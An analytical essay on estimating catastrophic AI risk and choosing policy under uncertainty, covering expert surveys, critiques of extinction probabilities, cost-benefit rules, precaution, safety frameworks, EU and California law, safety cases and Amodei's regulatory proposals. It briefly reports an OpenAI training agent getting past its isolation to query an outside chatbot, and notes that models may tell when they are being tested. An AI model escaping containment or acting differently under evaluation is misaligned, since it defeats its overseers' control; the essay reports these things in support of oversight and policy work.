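"Catastrophic" here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or harm to society on a similar scale, such as the global collapse of democracy, so it includes outcomes far less severe than extinction. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year. Americans alone reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. An expert who added up five years of AI-assisted fraud around the world could reach $100 billion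 without imagining any single disaster.

The figures are also arithmetic means, so a minority of very high estimates can raise them. They can't be added to get the chance of at least one catastrophe. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing one, the combined probability would be 85% if the risks were independent, but could be as low as 10% if they all depended on the same events. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this combined probability.

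The table compares several estimates. All are medians except the last.

| Who | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, AI experts (2022) | AI causes human extinction | 3% by 2100 |
| Tournament, superforecasters (2022) | The same | 0.38% by 2100 |
| LEAP experts (2026) | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years | 0.3% by 2030, 5% by 2100 |
| LEAP experts (2026) | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 62% by 2050 |
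| Saeri and colleagues' experts (2025) | AI with dangerous capabilities causes a catastrophe, as defined above | 21.5% by 2030 |

Differing definitions explain much of the spread, but probably not all. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a one-in-four chance that the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage would happen by 2031, assuming that it happens at all. That is close to the figure from Saeri and colleagues for a single risk, although 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues' broader definition of harm to society and their use of means rather than medians may partly explain why the figures are so close. They also acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that their panel had no record as forecasters.

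The LEAP survey also included risk estimates for different speeds of AI progress. The median expert gave a 2% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10% chance if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. These estimates are more useful than a single overall number because readers can weight them by how likely they think each scenario is.

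Even experienced survey designers can ask a question that doesn't measure what they report. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, one question asked what percentage of panellists in 2030 would describe progress as "rapid", but the survey report presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a fifth of panellists to call it rapid, would have answered 20%.

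AI models can now make such forecasts too. In September 2026, the institute asked four leading models how likely it is that a catastrophe will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Their median estimate was 6%, three times the human experts' figure, and individual estimates ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers don't yet know how far this skill extends to unusual ones. A model's forecasts about extinction therefore have the same weakness as a superforecaster's. They also aren't fully independent evidence, since models are trained on what people have written about the risk.

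### The case against extinction probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base decisions on any of these extinction estimates. They say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past cases, a theory or a record of good judgement, but that none of these can support an estimate for AI extinction.

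Forecasters have tried several reference classes, including the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these provides information about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Some researchers have used theory instead, estimating how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but these estimates depend on doubtful assumptions and don't address loss of control.

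That leaves judgement, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". Judgement can still deserve trust if the forecaster has often been right about similar questions. But a good record on elections is no reason to believe someone's forecast of an alien landing, and Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction caused by AI is equally unlike anything forecasters have practised on.

They also argue mathematically that even a long record could not show that a forecaster exaggerates small risks. Suppose forecasters F and G predict different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G never reports less than 1%. Both receive a log score, the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened.

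F and G use different rules for only 1% of events. On those, F's average advantage is of the order of 0.01, so over all events it is of the order of

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Luck makes the scores vary much more than this. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the average over N forecasts has a random error of about √(0.1/N). With a hundred million forecasts, that error is 0.00003, small enough for F's advantage to show. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion forecasts. (These are orders of magnitude. An exact calculation for the log score gives about two billion forecasts for a 95% chance that F comes out ahead.)

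The number is so large mainly because F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both equally wherever they agreed, and about 110,000 questions would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,100 would be enough. A large exaggeration is even easier to detect. If one forecaster gives a probability of 1% to each of 300 independent events, another gives one in a million, and none of the events happens, then by the rule of three that is already good evidence against the first forecaster.

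Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call the systematic overestimation of small risks "empirically undetectable". Tournament organisers could detect it by asking hundreds of questions about unlikely events. But those questions would have to cover events like unusual accidents or sudden coups, and someone who judged them well might still be wrong about AI. The argument about missing reference classes therefore still holds, and it doesn't depend on the figure of a hundred million.

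Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. These concerns are reasonable, but their further argument about incentives is weaker. The log score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens, so they conclude that an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of their range. But someone torn evenly between 1% and 0.01% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%. That is the correct probability for a person with those beliefs, even though it is much higher than 0.01%.

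### Replies to the case against

One reply is that a government can't avoid the question by refusing to name a number. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. On costs and benefits alone, it is worth adopting if that chance is above

10 billion / (0.5 × 10 trillion) = 0.2%

A government that rejects the measure because the risk is too small is acting as if the probability were below 0.2%. Officials therefore often need only decide whether the risk is above or below a threshold, which is easier than choosing between 3% and 5%, although this doesn't make the published estimates more accurate.

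Supporters of forecasting also argue that people can see their disagreements more clearly when they state risks as numbers. Two officials may both call a risk "serious" when one means 1 in 10,000 and the other 1 in 5. Once they state figures, they can ask which step in the reasoning they disagree about and what would change their minds. But people can interpret figures differently too. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her probability of doom was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would want a figure about a thousand times lower before calling themselves optimists.

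The most important reply, which a reader made in a comment under the essay, is that unreliable estimates may be too low as well as too high. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase it. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asks why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

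Ignorance doesn't justify a high estimate. titotal imagines someone who knows nothing about volcanoes and, to avoid seeming overconfident, puts the chance of a huge eruption of the Yellowstone supervolcano in the next 50 years at 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which is 700 times lower.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no forecaster's record can justify a particular estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI. A government that restricts AI only because the median expert said 3% cannot give a good reason to reject the superforecasters' 0.38%, or a figure far below both. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't show that the risk is small, because they deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate it. They do so on the grounds that those who want to restrict people's freedom must justify their estimates, which is a defensible rule about who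 has to persuade whom in a democracy.

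## Deciding before the harm can be observed

Officials who can't tell whether a risk is 3% or 0.38% still have to decide what to do about it. How much evidence they need depends on the cost of each possible mistake. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, which means acting against a harm that was never coming, and M the cost of a miss, which means failing to act against one that was. If the harm has probability p, acting is better on average when

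p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as p > F/(F + M). Jurors who think it ten times as bad to convict an innocent person as to acquit a guilty one should convict only if they are more than 91% sure. An office that loses $5,000 of work in an evacuation, and would lose the equivalent of $10 million by ignoring a real fire, should evacuate whenever the chance of a fire is above about 1 in 2,000. Its staff should obey an alarm that is false 99 times out of 100, although no court would convict on evidence that weak.

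### Comparing the avoidable loss with the cost

Most safety measures reduce a risk without removing it. Suppose a harm would cost L and has probability p, and a measure costs C and prevents a share r of such harms. Without the measure, the expected loss is pL. With it, the total is C + (1 − r)pL. The measure is worth its cost if

p × rL > C

where rL is the avoidable loss. (This is the earlier rule with F = C and M = rL − C.)

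A government might consider requiring outside security tests of AI models, which would cost developers $1 billion a year. Suppose an AI-assisted attack on the power grid would cost $500 billion and the tests would prevent a quarter of such attacks. The avoidable loss is then $125 billion, and the tests are worthwhile if the yearly chance of an attack without them is above 0.8%, because 0.8% of $125 billion is $1 billion. They would prevent an average of $2.5 billion in losses a year if that chance is 2%, but only $125 million if it is 0.1%.

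### Irreversible losses and the value of waiting

Some decisions can't be reversed. For example, a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, can't recall the copies that people download. Suppose publishing would bring $10 billion in benefits but carry a 5% chance of enabling $100 billion in harm. The expected gain is 10 − (0.05 × 100) = $5 billion, so the simple rule of weighing expected benefits against expected harms favours publishing.

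Now suppose that a year of study would show for certain whether the model is dangerous, and that the delay would cost $1 billion of the benefits. The developer would then publish the model only if it was safe, for an expected gain of 0.95 × 9 = $8.55 billion. Waiting is better by $3.55 billion, even though publishing at once also has a positive expected gain. If the study were imperfect but never mistook a safe model for a dangerous one, waiting would still be better as long as the study detected at least 22% of dangerous models.

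The answer changes if the developer keeps the model on its own servers and can switch it off. If a dangerous model would do $2 billion of damage and bring no benefits before the developer withdrew it, releasing at once is worth (0.95 × 10) − (0.05 × 2) = $9.4 billion, more than waiting is worth. This assumes somebody would notice the damage in time.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the general argument about irreversible decisions in 1974, using the example of building on wild land that nobody could later restore. The argument doesn't always favour caution, because delay can also cause irreversible harm. A patient may die, for example, while a regulator waits for more data on a drug that could have saved them.

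### Where the rule breaks down

In a story by Nick Bostrom, a mugger who forgot his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. Pascal thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep his promise. The mugger raises the offer until the expected gain exceeds the value of the wallet.

Arguments about the far future can go wrong in the same way. If 10³⁰ people might live in the future, a project that lowers the chance of extinction by 10⁻²⁰ saves ten billion lives on average. But nobody has evidence that the figure is 10⁻²⁰ rather than 10⁻²⁵, or that the project lowers the chance at all rather than slightly raising it. One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, but small risks can add up. With a cut-off of one in a million, a thousand separate projects that each carry a risk of 0.9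 in a million would all pass, and together they would carry a risk of about 1 in 1,100.

Most published estimates of the risk from AI are far too large for this objection to apply, but they differ widely. In the power grid example, suppose the yearly chance of an attack could be anything from 0.01% to 10%. The tests would save between $12.5 million and $12.5 billion a year, for a cost of $1 billion. An analyst who assigns equal probability to each tenfold step in the range gets an average chance of 1.4%, which is above the 0.8% threshold. If the top of the range is 1% instead of 10%, the average drops to 0.2% and the tests would cost more than they save. The decision therefore depends on the upper end of the range, for which there is usually the least evidence.

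Cheap measures mostly avoid this problem. If the same tests cost $10 million, they would be worth the money at any chance above 0.008%, which is below the whole range.

### Precaution has risks too

Precautionary principles are meant to guide decisions when there is no reliable estimate of the probability of harm. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of academics and campaigners issued in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity.

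The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the stronger kind of principle forbids everything, including precaution, because every option has some danger that nobody has ruled out. After the Fukushima accident, Germany closed nuclear plants earlier than planned. Stephen Jarvis and two other economists estimated in 2019 that fossil-fuel plants replaced much of the lost power and that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Slowing AI could likewise cause harm if it delays medical treatments or, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues, deprives people of the best tools for defending themselves against other AI systems.

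Sunstein's objection doesn't refute the Rio version of the precautionary principle, which says only that uncertainty doesn't justify inaction. But the Rio version covers only "cost-effective" measures, and identifying those requires the comparison of costs and probabilities that the principle was supposed to avoid.

According to Gasiola and colleagues, the precautionary principle played a key role in European rules on environmental, health and safety hazards. They read the EU's AI Act as a balancing exercise in which lawmakers weigh a system's potential harm against its purpose, then the reduction in risk against the burden of regulation. For example, the Act bans systems that infer employees' emotions, except for medical and safety uses.

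### Robust choices and limits set in advance

Another approach is to choose a measure that does acceptably well whatever the true probability is. The table adds a third option to the power-grid example, a year-long halt to new AI models, which costs $30 billion and prevents 90% of attacks. Each figure is the option's regret, which is how many billions of dollars more it costs on average than the best option for that row.

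| Yearly chance of an attack | Do nothing | Outside tests | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0 | 1 | 30 |
| 1% | 0.25 | 0 | 26 |
| 10% | 15 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 50% | 195 | 134 | 0 |

Someone who considers only the top three rows and wants to minimize the largest possible regret will choose the tests, which in those rows cost at most $3.5 billion more than the best option. Adding the bottom row makes the halt the better choice. The method needs no probabilities for the rows, but people who disagree about the risk will disagree about which rows to include.

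Some measures are robust for the simpler reason that they also protect against other threats. A hospital that fixes security flaws in its software faster is also safer from human hackers, so the money is not wasted if AI-run attacks turn out to be rare.

Regulators can also set an acceptable level of risk before anyone measures the risk, as British guidelines on nuclear waste did. Kent applied their standard to colliders. Setting the limit early matters because a company with a finished model has strong reasons to find its risk acceptable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) add in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that an explicit limit lets others see when a company later weakens its standards.

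Few AI companies had set a limit on the risk they would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, many from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining this limit, and many used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. Several judged their risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the whole industry without any company breaking its own rule. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. A company that adopted the best existing practice for every criterion would have scored 54%, so immature science was not the only reason for the low scores. The scores cover what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do.

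A limit on the probability of catastrophe is of little use if nobody can estimate that probability to within a factor of a thousand. Companies therefore tend to set thresholds for what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and link each one to safeguards. These thresholds are easier to check, but somebody still has to show that the safeguards keep the risk low enough.

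### The evidence dilemma

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments that have to regulate AI. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may expose society to serious harm.

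The argument for waiting is weaker here than in the example of the published weights, because companies keep releasing models while a government waits, whereas a developer's model stays unreleased while the study runs. The evidence may also be out of date when it arrives, as it usually was in the trials with novices. If a government postpones a rule for two years, hardly anyone may still use the models that were studied.

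Governments can also miss the time when a change is easy to make. Bommasani and colleagues point out that researchers were already calling for better computer security in 1976, when an article documented 339 computer-related crimes. In 1988 a student's program spread out of control and infected 5–10% of the machines on the internet within a day. By then engineers had built much on the insecure design, and the weaknesses persisted as the network became commercial. This warning came true, but false alarms, such as the one about smoke from Kuwait's oil wells, could support the opposite lesson.

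### Who benefits from a high standard of evidence?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject AI extinction probabilities as a basis for policy, think that a government owes people reasons they can examine before it restricts them. Strict limits on AI could cost companies billions of dollars and deprive the public of useful products, and a government that can impose them based on private hunches could justify almost anything. Rules without public evidence are also hard to correct, because nobody knows what finding would show that they were a mistake.

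Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, and that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. The history of tobacco supports them. Bommasani and colleagues describe how cigarette companies drowned out independent research linking smoking to lung cancer, while weak federal rules overrode stronger state ones. Oil companies had internal simulations of climate change that outsiders could not check at the time. Bommasani and colleagues explicitly don't accuse AI companies of the same motives, but AI companies do control most of the evidence, so a government that demands proof of danger before it requires disclosure may never get that proof.

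Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different measures. A ban that costs $30 billion needs much better evidence than a reporting rule that costs a few million. It is a mistake to reject a reporting rule because the evidence would not support a ban, or to impose a ban on evidence that supports only a reporting rule.

### Policies that produce evidence

Casper and his co-authors conclude that regulation should begin by helping people find and study the risks. Such a policy can be valuable even if it prevents no harm directly, because it improves later decisions. In the example of the published weights, the perfect study was worth $3.55 billion after subtracting the cost of the delay.

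Incident reporting makes it possible to count the precursors of harm. American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA since 1976, and they do so partly because NASA has no power to punish them. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a similar system for harms that AI models cause after release. Analysts could turn the reports into rates only if they knew how much people use each model.

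A single report can still contain useful measurements. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training got past its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the company's timeline, reported in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), monitoring software detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the job took 2.5 hours. Risk modellers who had assumed that staff would shut down an escaping agent within minutes could now correct that step. OpenAI says that it can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though a person or program still has to give the order.

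Outside testing helps because a developer has an interest in finding its own model safe. Bommasani and colleagues want legal protection for independent researchers who test models in good faith. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes how staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work inside the company under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. They can see far more than a tester who only sends prompts. But they work there at OpenAI's invitation, and METR's work at Anthropic has shown that the public may never see the most informative findings.

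Disclosure and whistleblower protection let outsiders compare what a company promised with what it did. The framework scores suggest that disclosure alone can produce documents too vague to check, so it works best when a law specifies what a company must publish.

### Legal duties in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers can show compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria. One criterion, Measure 3.3, is risk modelling, which means working out how a model could lead to harm. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that experts disagree on what they are. A developer could therefore defend anything from a few written scenarios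 to a simulation with hundreds of estimates. The European Commission was due to gain powers to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, the successor to the bill that Newsom vetoed, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the website TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who report concerns.

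SB 53 requires a developer to say what it will do and then do it, but doesn't set a maximum risk or prescribe a method. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is at most 0.2% of a covered company's revenue, and penalizing broken commitments gives a company a reason to promise little.

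The compute threshold may also miss important models, since Anthropic says most Claude models released in 2026 fall below it. Bommasani and colleagues had advised lawmakers to make such thresholds easy to revise or replace.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It shifts the burden of proof to the developer. British regulators made oil companies write one for each offshore platform after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that governments consider using safety cases to assess whether AI companies comply with future rules.

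According to Stelling and colleagues, the main arguments available to an AI developer are that the model is unable to cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, and that the model is unlikely to try. Inability is the easiest to support with tests, but it stops being true as models improve. The argument that a model is unlikely to try is weakened most when models can tell they are being tested.

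OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the safeguards the company relies on at each stage. During research it depends on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm. When employees start using a model at work, the model can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so its own good behaviour matters more. Before each move to wider use, a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a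 release if the evidence is inadequate. The most capable models also undergo outside tests before public release. But these are company rules, and OpenAI's own staff and a committee of its foundation's board judge whether the evidence is good enough.

A safety case can fail if the people preparing it assume from the start that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although its safety case had recently been completed. An official review in 2009 found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown for more than 30 years. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a "defensible" argument, and this requires somebody whose job is to attack it.

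### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

At the end of November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed making much of this compulsory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI has a fixed probability of disaster, like a throw of "grim cosmic dice", because the risk depends on how people build and govern it. For the simple rule, the useful question is how much a measure would reduce the risk.

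The plan includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help to build the next one. The value of this wait depends on what testers can learn during it. They would have time for an expert campaign of attacks on the model, but not for a laboratory trial with novices.

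David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture is when companies bend regulation to their own advantage, for example through rules only rich firms can afford to follow. Anthropic does have a lot to gain. After Amodei's first essay in September, Karpf wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf wants regulation but doubts the industry should be trusted to police itself.

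Anthropic's interest is a good reason to have someone else write the rules and choose the evaluators, but it doesn't show that the measures would fail. Congress could reduce the advantage to large firms by exempting small ones, as SB 53 mostly does, though a small firm with a dangerous model would then be exempt too.

None of Amodei's proposals was law in early December. Sam Altman and Elon Musk had welcomed the September essay, and OpenAI says it wants mandatory national safety requirements. But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and could pass a bill, but President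 Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto it.
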